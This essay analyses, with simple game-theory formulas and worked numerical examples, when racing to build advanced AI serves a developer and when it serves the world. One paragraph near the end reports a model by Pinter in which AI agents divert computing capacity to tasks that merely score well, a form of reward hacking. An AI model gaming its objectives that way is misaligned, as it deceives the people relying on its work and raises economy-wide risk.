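# Being first to build safe advanced AI: the developer's interest and the world's interest

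## The question and the quantities it depends on

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that would do most intellectual work better than people can. A company that completed such a system well before its rivals could gain a very large commercial or strategic lead. The system could also cause a disaster, for instance if its makers lost control of it, and the risk of disaster depends partly on how long they spend on testing and safety research first. A developer therefore has reasons both to hurry and to take its time. A disaster would also affect people outside the company, who might not share in the profits. Whether being first is good for a developer, and whether it is good for everyone else, are questions for economics and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose), but the answers depend on facts about AI.

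Suppose a laboratory's system is nearly ready. Its engineers want six more months of tests, and a rival is about three months behind. If the laboratory runs all the tests, the rival will probably finish first, with a system that nobody at the laboratory has examined. If it skips most of them, it will probably win, but with a system that its own engineers understand less well than they would like. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a smaller version of this choice. A company has an image-recognition model that performs very well, but its engineers have not properly evaluated it in the real world. The company deploys it anyway for fear that a competitor will get to market first. An image-recognition model can fail badly and anger the public, but a much more powerful system could do harm too large for any company to repair.

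In late 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories are competing while saying that the competition is too fast. In September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers, including his own company Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Product launches continued, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed in October. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt but again asked for a slower pace, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The forum user StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling that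 delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same week OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also asked for limits on how far AI may outstrip people.

### Some economics and game theory

An expected value is an average weighted by probability. It equals the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its chance of happening. A one-in-four chance of winning £100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £25.

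A first-mover advantage is what a company gains by arriving before the others, beyond what it gains from having a good product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the usual sources: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They concede that the advantage may be weak or missing in AI, because a follower can use the leader's research and enters a market it knows more about, with more settled rules. They assume at least a moderate advantage for the leader and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

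An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A company that does not pay for such harm will tend to spend too little on preventing it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls the version that matters most for AI a "hazard externality", in which a laboratory that speeds up gets the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger.

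A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome need not be good for the players. Suppose two laboratories both cut their testing. Each still has roughly the same chance of being first, as Askell and colleagues point out, but both now have riskier systems. Yet each may be unwilling to restore its tests alone, because the other would then pull ahead.

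### Notation and a running example

To be first, in the sense that matters for this problem, is to complete an advanced AI system, powerful enough to give its maker a large lead, before any rival does. A convenient notation comes from a 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, whose author worked on it with Nuño Sempere. There are two developers. The first has a chance *f* of finishing before the second. If it does, its system is safe with probability *s1*; if the rival finishes first, the rival's system is safe with probability *s2*. The developer puts a value *a* on its own safe win and *b* on a safe win by the rival, with disaster at 0 whoever causes it. Its expected value from the race is then

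*v* = *f* · *a* · *s1* + (1 − *f*) · *b* · *s2*

A further quantity, *n*, is what the developer gets if nobody builds the system yet. The post has a similar quantity, for a case where a lone developer either succeeds by some date or fails and leaves the world as it was. Because *n* includes the chance that somebody builds a safe system later, it can be high, and it can exceed *a* if people will probably be wiser by then.

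Capital letters stand for the values of the same three outcomes to everyone, developers included. *A* is the value of the developer's safe win, *B* of the rival's safe win, and *N* of nobody building yet, with disaster again set at 0. Replacing *a* and *b* with *A* and *B* in the formula gives the race's expected value for the world.

| Quantity | Symbol | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer is first | *f* | 0.5 |
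| Chance that the developer's system is safe, if it comes first | *s1* | 0.8 |
| Chance that the rival's system is safe, if it comes first | *s2* | 0.8 |
| Developer's value for its own safe win | *a* | 100 |
| Developer's value for the rival's safe win | *b* | 40 |
| Developer's value for nobody building yet | *n* | 70 |
| World's value for the developer's safe win | *A* | 100 |
| World's value for the rival's safe win | *B* | 100 |
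| World's value for nobody building yet | *N* | 70 |
| Disaster, for the developer and for the world | none | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. People disagree widely even about the chance of disaster, which the table puts at 20 percent. Gan runs his model at both 75 percent and 25 percent, and describes his figures as a scenario, not an estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns readers to put little weight on the numbers in such payoff tables beyond the order in which they rank the outcomes. An expected-value calculation also depends on the ratios between the payoffs, but not on their absolute sizes, so doubling *a*, *b* and *n* together changes no decision. For the same reason, the developer's 100 and the world's 100 are on separate scales and do not represent the same amount.

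The gap between *a* and *b* is called enmity, a term that goes back to the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It is the share of a safe win's value that a developer loses when the rival wins safely instead, or *e* = 1 − *b*/*a*, which is 0.6 in the example. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer values the rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1 it values that win no more than a disaster.

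Because disaster is set at 0, the worse the developer thinks a disaster would be, the less it matters on this scale who wins safely. Suppose the developer decides that a disaster would be worth −900 on the old scale instead of 0. Adding 900 to every value puts disaster back at 0, and dividing by ten then makes *a*, *b* and *n* 100, 94 and 97. Enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.06, although the developer likes its rival no better than before.

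Using a single number *f* also assumes that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. One commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* would model it as hundreds of rounds, in each of which a company gains money and power according to how much it has invested in capability so far. The two-developer formula fits best if one period of the contest matters much more than the rest.

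### "Safe" and "broadly beneficial"

A system is safe, in the sense of *s1* and *s2*, if it does not cause a disaster such as loss of human control. A safe system may still not be broadly beneficial, which requires that most of the gains reach people other than its developer. For example, a company could build a safe system that does exactly what its owners want, keep nearly all the proceeds and use its position to shut out competitors.

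Everyday usage blurs this distinction. Askell and colleagues, for example, use "responsible development" for work that makes a system safe, secure against misuse and good for society. That suits their purpose, but a calculation of who should want what has to keep these parts separate because they affect different quantities. More testing raises *s1*. An agreement to share profits, such as the windfall clause in the 2021 paper's title, changes who gains from a safe win but not the technology itself. The starting values have *A* = *B* = 100, which assumes that the world gets as much from one developer's safe win as from the other's. That is a strong assumption, and a developer that believes itself more public-spirited than its rival will reject it.

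### Three questions that people run together

"Should we race?" can be about at least three things: whether anybody should build the system yet, which developer should win if somebody is going to build it, and how much safety is worth giving up to finish sooner.

Whether to build at all depends on whether the race is worth more than waiting. For the developer in the example, the race is worth 0.5 × 100 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 40 × 0.8 = 56 and waiting is worth 70. For the world, the race is worth 80 and waiting is worth 70. So this developer is better off if nobody builds the system yet, but the world is better off if somebody does. Many readers will expect the opposite, which a small change in the values can produce. A company that will run short of money if it waits might have *n* = 50, and a more patient world might have *N* = 90. The race is then better than waiting for the developer but worse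 for the world.

But a developer cannot choose *n* alone. If it drops out while the rival carries on, it gets *b* · *s2*, which is 32, and staying in is worth 56, so it stays in even though it would prefer that nobody raced. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company thinks its own system is worse than no system at all but releases it anyway, because it expects the rival's to be even worse.

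Which developer should win is a separate question. The developer compares *a* · *s1*, which is 80, with *b* · *s2*, which is 32, and strongly prefers to win. For the world, *A* · *s1* and *B* · *s2* are both 80, so neither winner is better.

Neither comparison determines how fast the developer should go. A laboratory that would much rather win than lose may still be right to finish its tests. Skipping them raises *f* but lowers *s1*, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of each change. *Against racing to AGI* uses "racing" to mean this willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage.

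There is a little experimental evidence on how people handle that last choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put participants in pairs and had them choose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the round before. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, though that link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest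 analyses. Both findings come from exploratory analyses done after the planned tests had failed, so they are suggestive at most. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game has no externality and is in that respect milder than an AI developer's situation.

### The developers' joint interest and the world's interest

If each developer acting alone goes too fast, an obvious remedy is for them to agree on a pace. The "collective interest" in such an agreement could mean either the developers' joint interest, which is what would be best for all the competing developers taken together, or the world's interest, which is what would be best for everyone affected, including the developers.

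Askell and colleagues use a price war to show how far a developer's interest can differ from the world's. The companies in a price war would all be better off if they all stopped, but their customers benefit while it continues. Competition law exists partly to keep companies from agreeing not to compete in this way. International Business Times Australia reported that critics called the understanding the laboratories reached in September 2026 a cartel.

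The running example has the same split. Suppose the rival's values mirror the developer's and a point is worth the same to both. A safe win by either one gives the pair 100 + 40 = 140 points. With safety at 0.8, the race is worth 112 to them jointly, while waiting is worth 70 to each, or 140 in total, so they would agree to wait. The world gets 80 from the race and 70 from waiting, so it does better if they race.

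Conversely, a pace that suits every developer may be too fast for everyone else. Gan works out the pace that would maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, but distinguishes it from the social optimum because the joint payoff excludes consumers' gains and outsiders' losses. In a catastrophe, developers would lose their companies and whatever else they have at stake. Other people could each lose as much or more, and there are vastly more of them.

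## When being first serves the developer

Under the expected-value formula in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, the condition for a developer to give up safety for a better chance of winning is stricter than the condition for preferring to win.

### What the race is worth to one developer

Only the two safe wins add anything to the developer's expected value, because a disaster counts as 0. Its own safe win has probability *f* · *s1* and the rival's has probability (1 − *f*) · *s2*, which gives

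*v* = *f* · *a* · *s1* + (1 − *f*) · *b* · *s2*

In the running example the developer's own wins contribute 40 of the 56 points and the rival's contribute 16.

If both systems stay as they are, the developer prefers its own win to the rival's when

*a* · *s1* > *b* · *s2*

Equivalently, *s1*/*s2* must exceed *b*/*a*, which is 1 minus enmity. If enmity is 0.6, the developer prefers to win when its system is more than 0.4 times as likely to be safe as the rival's. If the rival's system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the developer's needs a chance above 0.32. A developer with no enmity would want the safer system to come first, whoever made it.

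### How much safety to give up for speed

A higher chance of winning usually costs something. In the post each developer has a fixed stock of resources and divides it between safety and capability, and capability is what brings the finish closer. Let *r* be the share that goes to capability, and let a prime mark the rate at which a quantity changes as *r* rises. Then *f′* is positive and *s1′* is negative. The rival's safety *s2* does not move, because the rule takes the rival's conduct as given. The developer's expected value changes at the rate

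*v′* = *f′* · *a* · *s1* + *f* · *a* · *s1′* − *f′* · *b* · *s2*

The first term is the gain from winning more often. The second, which is negative, is the loss from winning with a less safe system. The third is the value of the rival's safe wins that no longer happen. Moving resources to capability pays if *v′* is above zero, that is, if

*f′* · (*a* · *s1* − *b* · *s2*) > −*f* · *a* · *s1′*

Dividing both sides by *f′* · *a* · *s1*, which is positive, gives the post's rule:

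(−*s1′*/*s1*) ÷ (*f′*/*f*) < 1 − (*b* · *s2*)/(*a* · *s1*)

The left side is the fall in safety divided by the rise in the chance of winning, each as a proportion of its starting level. The right side is a limit, equal to the proportion of its expected value from winning that the developer would lose if the rival won instead. If the two systems are equally safe, the limit equals enmity.

The developer in the example could raise *f* from 0.50 to 0.55 by cutting *s1* from 0.80 to 0.76. Its chance of winning would rise by 10 percent of its starting level and its safety would fall by 5 percent, so the ratio of the loss to the gain would be 0.5. This is below the limit of 1 − 32/80, or 0.6, so the cut would raise *v* from 56 to 56.2.

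The developer gains only 0.2 points. Raising its chance of getting 80 instead of 32 by five percentage points adds 2.4 points, but its system is now worth 4 points less in the 55% of cases where it wins, which subtracts 2.2. The world, which in the example values both safe wins equally, loses from the same cut in safety. The rule is exact only for very small steps. For a step of this size, the ratio has to be below about 0.55, because the lower safety level also applies to the extra wins.

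A second cut of the same size takes *f* to 0.60 and *s1* to 0.72, which brings *v* back down to 56. As the developer speeds up, more of what it stands to gain depends on its own system, and that system gets less safe. If safety trades for speed at this rate, the developer does best to stop at *f* = 0.55.

A developer that is behind gains more from the same cut. At *f* = 0.20, five more points are a relative rise of 25 percent, the ratio is 0.2, and *v* rises from 41.6 to 43. At *f* = 0.80, they are a relative rise of only 6.25 percent, the ratio is 0.8, and *v* falls from 70.4 to 69.4. So a clear favourite should finish its tests when an outsider with the same values would skip some. Fernández Domingos and Han saw a weak tendency in the same direction among players who had fallen behind.

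The rule does not include *n*, the value of waiting. So if the race will continue regardless, a developer that wishes nobody were building the system has the same reason to trade safety for speed as one that is eager to build it.

The rule requires *f* to change gradually. The post begins with a cruder model in which whoever spends more on capability is certain to win. If two developers are level, either one can raise its chance of winning from a half to 1 by spending a tiny amount more. In the running example, this raises *v* from 56 to about 80 with almost no loss of safety. The rival can do the same, so each has a reason to keep outbidding the other. One commenter on the post doubts that such jumps are common in practice, because developers do not know who will win and a company can often capture a good deal of value without being first.

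### Different rivals, different answers

The post applies the rule to several kinds of opponent, and against most of them speeding up looks much less attractive than in the running example.

A lone developer working to a deadline can be treated as racing against failure. If it misses the deadline, the world carries on as before. In the formula, *n* replaces *b*, and *s2* becomes 1, because a system that nobody has built cannot cause a disaster. The limit is then 1 − *n*/(*a* · *s1*). The post sets the two safety levels equal here, so it has the developer work only on safety once *n* exceeds *a*. That threshold is too high, because the developer's own system is not certain to be safe. The developer should stop shifting resources to capability once *n* exceeds *a* · *s1*, which is 80 in the example rather than 100.

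A rival may also be more cautious than the developer. If *b* · *s2* is greater than *a* · *s1*, the limit is negative and no gain in speed justifies any loss of safety, so the developer should move resources from speed to safety. This will seldom be true for a hostile developer. With enmity at 0.6, the rival would have to be more than two and a half times as likely as the developer to build a safe system, which is impossible if the developer's own chance is 0.8. With enmity at 0.1 and the same developer, a rival with a 0.95 chance is cautious enough to make the limit negative.

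The developer may also think a disaster would be so terrible that it hardly matters who wins safely. Enmity is then very low (0.06 in the earlier rescaling), and if safety levels are equal, the limit is very low too. The table applies the same safety cut, with a ratio of 0.5, to each of these cases.

| Case | Changed values | Limit | Expected value before and after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | none | 0.60 | 56.0, then 56.2 |
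| No rival | missing the deadline is worth 70 | 0.125 | 75.0, then 73.3 |
| More cautious rival, little enmity | *b* = 90, *s2* = 0.95 | −0.07 | 82.8, then 80.3 |
| Disaster far worse | *b* = 94 after rescaling | 0.06 | 77.6, then 75.6 |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives disaster its own payoff in a similar formula for two states. A safe win is worth 1, the other side's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Adding *C* to each payoff puts disaster back at 0 and makes enmity *W*/(1 + *C*). So even if the winner takes all (*W* = 1), a state that thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 9) has an enmity of only 0.1.

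Each state in their model can race, with an assumed 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe, in which case it may still win. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. By their formulas, if the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the other state races, disaster must be about 8.9 times as bad, because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and both figures depend heavily on how much faster racing is assumed to make a state.

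### The reckless rival

Cutting corners looks most excusable when a reckless rival is very likely to win and very likely to cause a disaster if it does. The post originally got this case wrong.

Suppose the developer starts out safer but slower than the rival. As it moves resources to capability, its chance of winning rises linearly and its safety falls linearly, until it has copied the rival completely. At that point, its chance of winning is one half and the two are equally safe. For simplicity, let *b* = *a*, so that the developer cares only about a safe outcome.

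Over the whole course of the change, safety falls by *s1* − *s2* and the chance of winning rises by ½ − *f*. The rule needs both as proportions of their starting levels, which makes the ratio

((*s1* − *s2*)/*s1*) ÷ ((½ − *f*)/*f*)

When *b* = *a*, the limit is 1 − *s2*/*s1*, or (*s1* − *s2*)/*s1*. That factor cancels, leaving *f*/(½ − *f*) < 1, so the developer should speed up only if its chance of winning is below one quarter.

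The post divided the absolute fall in safety by the absolute rise in the chance of winning, then compared the result with a limit that is correct only for relative changes. Its answer therefore depended on how safe the developer's system was initially. A commenter found the mistake and calculated the figure of one quarter, and the author agreed.

The mistake can reverse the advice. Suppose a developer has a chance of winning of *f* = 0.1 and safety of *s1* = 0.8, its rival has safety of *s2* = 0.2, and a safe win by either is worth 100. Under the original condition, the developer should not speed up, which gives an expected value of 26. If it speeds up until its chance of winning is one quarter, its safety drops to 0.575 but its expected value rises to 29.4. If it speeds up until its safety matches the rival's, its expected value is 20, lower than if it had not sped up at all.

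The developer stops at a quarter because it does good only to the extent that it both wins and is safer than the rival. Its expected value is a fixed amount plus a multiple of *f* · (*s1* − *s2*). The first factor grows as the second shrinks, and their product peaks halfway between 0 and one half. A developer that starts above that point has no reason to go further. Enmity changes this only slightly in the numerical case, where lowering *b* from 100 to 40 moves the stopping point from 0.25 to 0.29, because so reckless a rival seldom produces a safe win for the developer to resent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions that the relationships are linear and that copying the rival gives an even chance.

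### When coming second is nearly as good

The calculations so far assume that *a* is at least as large as *b*, which is doubtful in many markets. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) sets four disadvantages of pioneering against its advantages. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they can wait until it is clear what works and what customers want, both of which raise *b*. New technology can open another way into the market, and an established pioneer can be slow to adapt, both of which lower *a*. If followers save more than they lose by arriving late, *b* exceeds *a*. The 2018 post assumes this does not happen, but in such a market two equally safe developers would each prefer the other to go first.

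Imitators can save a lot of money by free-riding on a pioneer's work. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite research by Mansfield, who found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and that rivals had copied 60 percent of them within four years. Knowledge reaches rivals when staff change jobs, researchers publish, and engineers take products apart. Lieberman and Montgomery add network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it, to the usual sources of first-mover advantage. Rapid technical progress makes a technological lead hard to keep because it gives rivals more chances to leap ahead. Lieberman judges in his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* that taking scarce resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

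Nearly four decades of research have not produced a general rule in favour of going first. Pioneers tend to have larger market shares, but a large share doesn't guarantee a large profit, and many pioneers fail and disappear from the data. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* quotes Lieberman's current view that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks industry giants should usually be fast followers and small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer.

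These studies cover things like nappies, copiers and money market funds, so they are a poor guide to a product that could speed up its maker's own research. Askell and colleagues point out that extremely rapid development would probably widen the gaps between companies, and that a company far enough ahead might use its position to undermine the others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the common assumption that an early lead in AI would last.

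In Gan's model, one number sets how much winning the commercial prize depends on when each laboratory arrives. At zero, the winner is chosen by chance, regardless of arrival dates. At very high values, the first to arrive almost always wins. With the value Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. He chose that value so that the laboratories in his model would race at a speed he had assumed.

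The winner of Gan's prize gets four times as much as a loser, which would mean an enmity of 0.75 if the first to arrive always won. But under Gan's formula, when two laboratories are three months apart, the leader has only a 56 percent chance of the prize. Arriving first is then worth about 2.67 units and arriving second about 2.33, so the enmity relevant to speed is 0.13. A year's lead would raise it to 0.40. With equal safety levels, neither figure is high enough to justify the safety cut in the running example.

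Leaks also weaken the link between effort and winning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gains from the leader's research until it overtakes. In the running example, if leaks give the rival half of what the developer gains by hurrying, the same safety cut raises *f* only to 0.525. That relative rise of 5 percent is no larger than the relative fall in safety, and *v* drops from 56 to 55.1.

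Gan also works out the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so being faster brings no reward. Delaying publication restores part of the reward, because the laboratory has a head start until it publishes. Secrecy has a similar effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where the longer a company's new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

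### Races with no finish line

The formula also assumes that the loser stops. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and concede that a losing state might build its own system anyway. Suppose that both developers finish sooner or later, that their risks are independent, and that a disaster from either system ruins everything. The world then has to survive both systems, whoever comes first, and the developer's expected value becomes

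*v* = *s1* · *s2* · (*f* · *a* + (1 − *f*) · *b*)

In the running example, this is 0.64 × 70, or 44.8. The safety cut that used to help the developer now lowers it to 0.608 × 73, or 44.4. In a race that ends with the first system, the developer's carelessness does no harm if the rival wins, because the developer's system never comes into use. If both systems eventually come into use, that carelessness adds to the risk whichever finishes first. The original formula would apply again if the winner could use its lead to stop the other project.

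Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual contest in which finishing first at one stage is worth only the head start it gives for the next, and the size of that head start matters a great deal. Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, models step-by-step innovation and finds that both firms try hardest when they are close together. When the gap is large, the leader has less to fear and the follower has less to hope for. Askell and colleagues conclude that the further ahead a company is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed.

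Such contests may still end with one company dominant. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had experimental subjects compete in races with no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up should have determined whether competition lasted or one side became entrenched, but most versions drifted towards an entrenched leader. If AI development did the same, the early rounds would decide who became the entrenched leader, and being first in them could be worth far more than the immediate profits.

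## When a developer's being first serves the world

Putting the world's values in place of the developer's turns the race formula into

*W* = *f* · *A* · *s1* + (1 − *f*) · *B* · *s2*

Suppose for now that a safe system does everyone the same amount of good whoever builds it, so that *A* = *B*. (A winner may well keep more than its share, which changes the answer.) Then *W* is *A* multiplied by the chance that the race ends safely, and the only thing about the winner that matters to the world is how safe its system is.

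### Which developer should win

The world is better off if the developer beats the rival whenever *s1* is greater than *s2*. The developer itself prefers to win whenever *s1*/*s2* is greater than *b*/*a*. So their interests conflict when

*b*/*a* < *s1*/*s2* < 1

If *s1* is 0.7, *s2* is 0.9 and *b*/*a* is 0.4, the developer's own win is worth 70 to it and the rival's is worth 36, so it prefers to win. Those wins are worth 70 and 90 to the world, so the rival should win. The developer would prefer the rival to win only if its own system had less than a 0.36 chance of being safe.

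The width of the range is 1 − *b*/*a*, which equals the enmity. If the developer fears disaster enough that *b*/*a* rises to 0.94, as in the earlier rescaling, the range shrinks to between 0.94 and 1. The same developer would then rather lose to the safer rival, because the rival's win is worth 84.6 to it and its own win is still worth 70.

If the rival's values mirror the developer's, the rival also wants to win, and in this example its winning would be better for the world. Whenever two developers both want to win and their systems are not equally safe, exactly one of them wants an outcome that conflicts with the world's interest.

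In markets where followers do better than pioneers, *b* exceeds *a*, and the developer may prefer to go second even when the world would do better if it went first. If *b* is 125, *s1* is 0.9 and *s2* is 0.8, the developer gets 90 from going first and 100 from letting the rival go first, so it waits. But the world gets 90 if the developer goes first and 80 if the rival does. A careful company that waits to copy a careless one can therefore do harm too.

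### How much safety the world would give up for speed

When *A* = *B*, the limit in the marginal rule from *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* becomes 1 − *s2*/*s1* for the world. If the systems are equally safe, the limit is 0, so no loss of safety is worth accepting merely to change the winner.

In the running example, the safety cut gains the developer 0.2 points but lowers the world's expected value from 80 to 77.8. The world gains nothing from the change of winner and gets a less safe system in 55 percent of cases. A rival with mirrored values loses about 3.3 points.

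If the rival is less safe, the world's limit is above 0 and some hurry is justified. The earlier calculation for a reckless rival set *b* equal to *a*, so its stopping point of 0.25 is also the world's. A developer with *b* at 40 would go on to 0.29, but the world loses only about 0.2 points out of 29.4 as a result. Enmity distorts the decision much more when the developers are similarly safe than when one is far more dangerous than the other.

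The formula doesn't include the benefit of getting safe AI sooner. If a safe system would save lives, having it six months earlier has value, and the world might accept a little more risk for that. But that would be a reason for any developer to go faster, regardless of which one finishes first.

### What would happen otherwise

Suppose *s1* is 0.6, *s2* is 0.5 and *N* is 70. The developer's system is worth 60 to the world, which is better than the 50 from the rival's system but worse than the 70 from nobody building yet. The developer can truthfully claim that the world is better off if it wins than if the rival does, and a critic can truthfully reply that the world would be better off still if nobody built yet. The right comparison depends on whether the rival would stop if the developer did. If everybody would stop, the developer should build only if *s1* · *A* exceeds *N*.

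A third possibility is a joint project, in which the two developers pool their work, take longer, and build a system with a 0.9 chance of being safe. The expected value to the world is 90 points, compared with 80 from the race and 70 from waiting. If the developers split the 140 points of a safe win evenly, each can expect 63. That is more than the 56 each expects from an even race, but a developer with more than about a 65 percent chance of winning would do better to refuse.

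A government could also enter the race itself. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They find that a cautious government project can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

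The first of those effects can be illustrated with a public project that has a 0.95 chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of winning, taken equally from the two developers. The world's expected value rises from 80 to 83 even if neither company changes its behaviour. The developer's expected value falls from 56 to 52.4 if it values a public win no more than a rival's, so it has a reason to object. The entrant must be cautious, because adding ordinary competitors in the same model makes the race more dangerous.

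### Four combinations of yes and no

The developer should want to build first if *a* · *s1* is more than it would get otherwise, and the world should want the developer to build first if *A* · *s1* is more than the world would get otherwise. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the value of the developer's system and the second is the value of the alternative.

| Developer | World | Case | Developer's values | World's values |
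|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safer developer, careless rival (*s1* = 0.9, *s2* = 0.7) | 90, 28 | 90, 70 |
| Yes | No | Less safe developer, careful rival (*s1* = 0.7, *s2* = 0.9) | 70, 36 | 70, 90 |
| No | Yes | Useful system that adds little to its maker's profits, no rival (*s1* = 0.8, *n* = 90, *N* = 70) | 80, 90 | 80, 70 |
| No | No | Dangerous system, no rival (*s1* = 0.5, *n* = *N* = 70) | 50, 70 | 50, 70 |

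The **yes and no** combination also occurs when neither developer is safer than the other. If both systems have a 0.6 chance of being safe, each developer prefers its own win, worth 60 to it, to the rival's, worth 24. But each would rather nobody built anything, which is worth 70 both to it and to the world. The world gets 60 from either system, so one developer dropping out would not help the world unless the other stopped too.

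Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a starker result from a model of two players deciding when to deploy. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe, and the first player to deploy takes the whole prize, worth *V*. Otherwise a disaster occurs and each player loses *D*. Because the player that holds back also loses *D*, *D* cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and a player deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/*π*.

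If *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 100, the players deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. If a player instead compared deploying with nobody deploying, and counted its own loss in a disaster, it would wait until the prize was worth 37.5. If it counted both players' losses, it would wait until the prize was worth 62.5. Doubling *D* raises the last two thresholds to 62.5 and 112.5, but the players still deploy at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds (12.5 to 37.5 before *D* doubles) the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

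Tan describes the highest threshold as the social planner's, but this planner adds up only the two players' payoffs and so represents the developers' joint interest. Counting outsiders' losses would raise the threshold, and counting their gains from a safe system would lower it.

The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally safe. Otherwise, a term remains, equal to *D* times the difference between the player's own chance of safety and the rival's. This term is negative for the less safe player, so a worse disaster does make that player more willing to let the rival go first.

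A company can hold back without anyone telling it to. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to the two firms only because it ends their profits for good. When the hazard is high enough, this concern for profits is enough to rule out an equilibrium in which both always race. The leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, until either safety or its rival catches up. Because the leader chooses that distance to protect only its own profits, it may still get further ahead of safety research than is best for the world. The firms would find restraint easier if they also counted losses to society.

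In the third row, being first would serve the world but not the developer. The developer may already have a profitable business that a disaster would destroy, while most of the new system's benefit would go to people who can't pay much for it. If every developer is in that position, nobody builds the system. This case seldom comes up in arguments about AGI, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar one, in which companies respond to the immediate gains from deployment, whereas a planner concerned with social welfare would also pay for public goods that help people check and steer AI.

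The closest thing to a formal example is a model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. In the model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks that merely score well, which raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. One version has two sectors, illustrated by consumer devices and software. Adding AI capacity to the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion can fall. Investors in devices get no reward for reducing diversion this way, so the market invests too little. Pinter chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. In his simpler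 one-sector economy, under the conditions he sets, the market invests too much.

### Why companies bear only part of the harm

In Gan's model, each of three laboratories takes into account only a third of the risk that its speed adds for the group, and none considers what outsiders could lose.

US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion nationwide. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even if future generations are given no weight, but no company has a commercial reason to spend that much.

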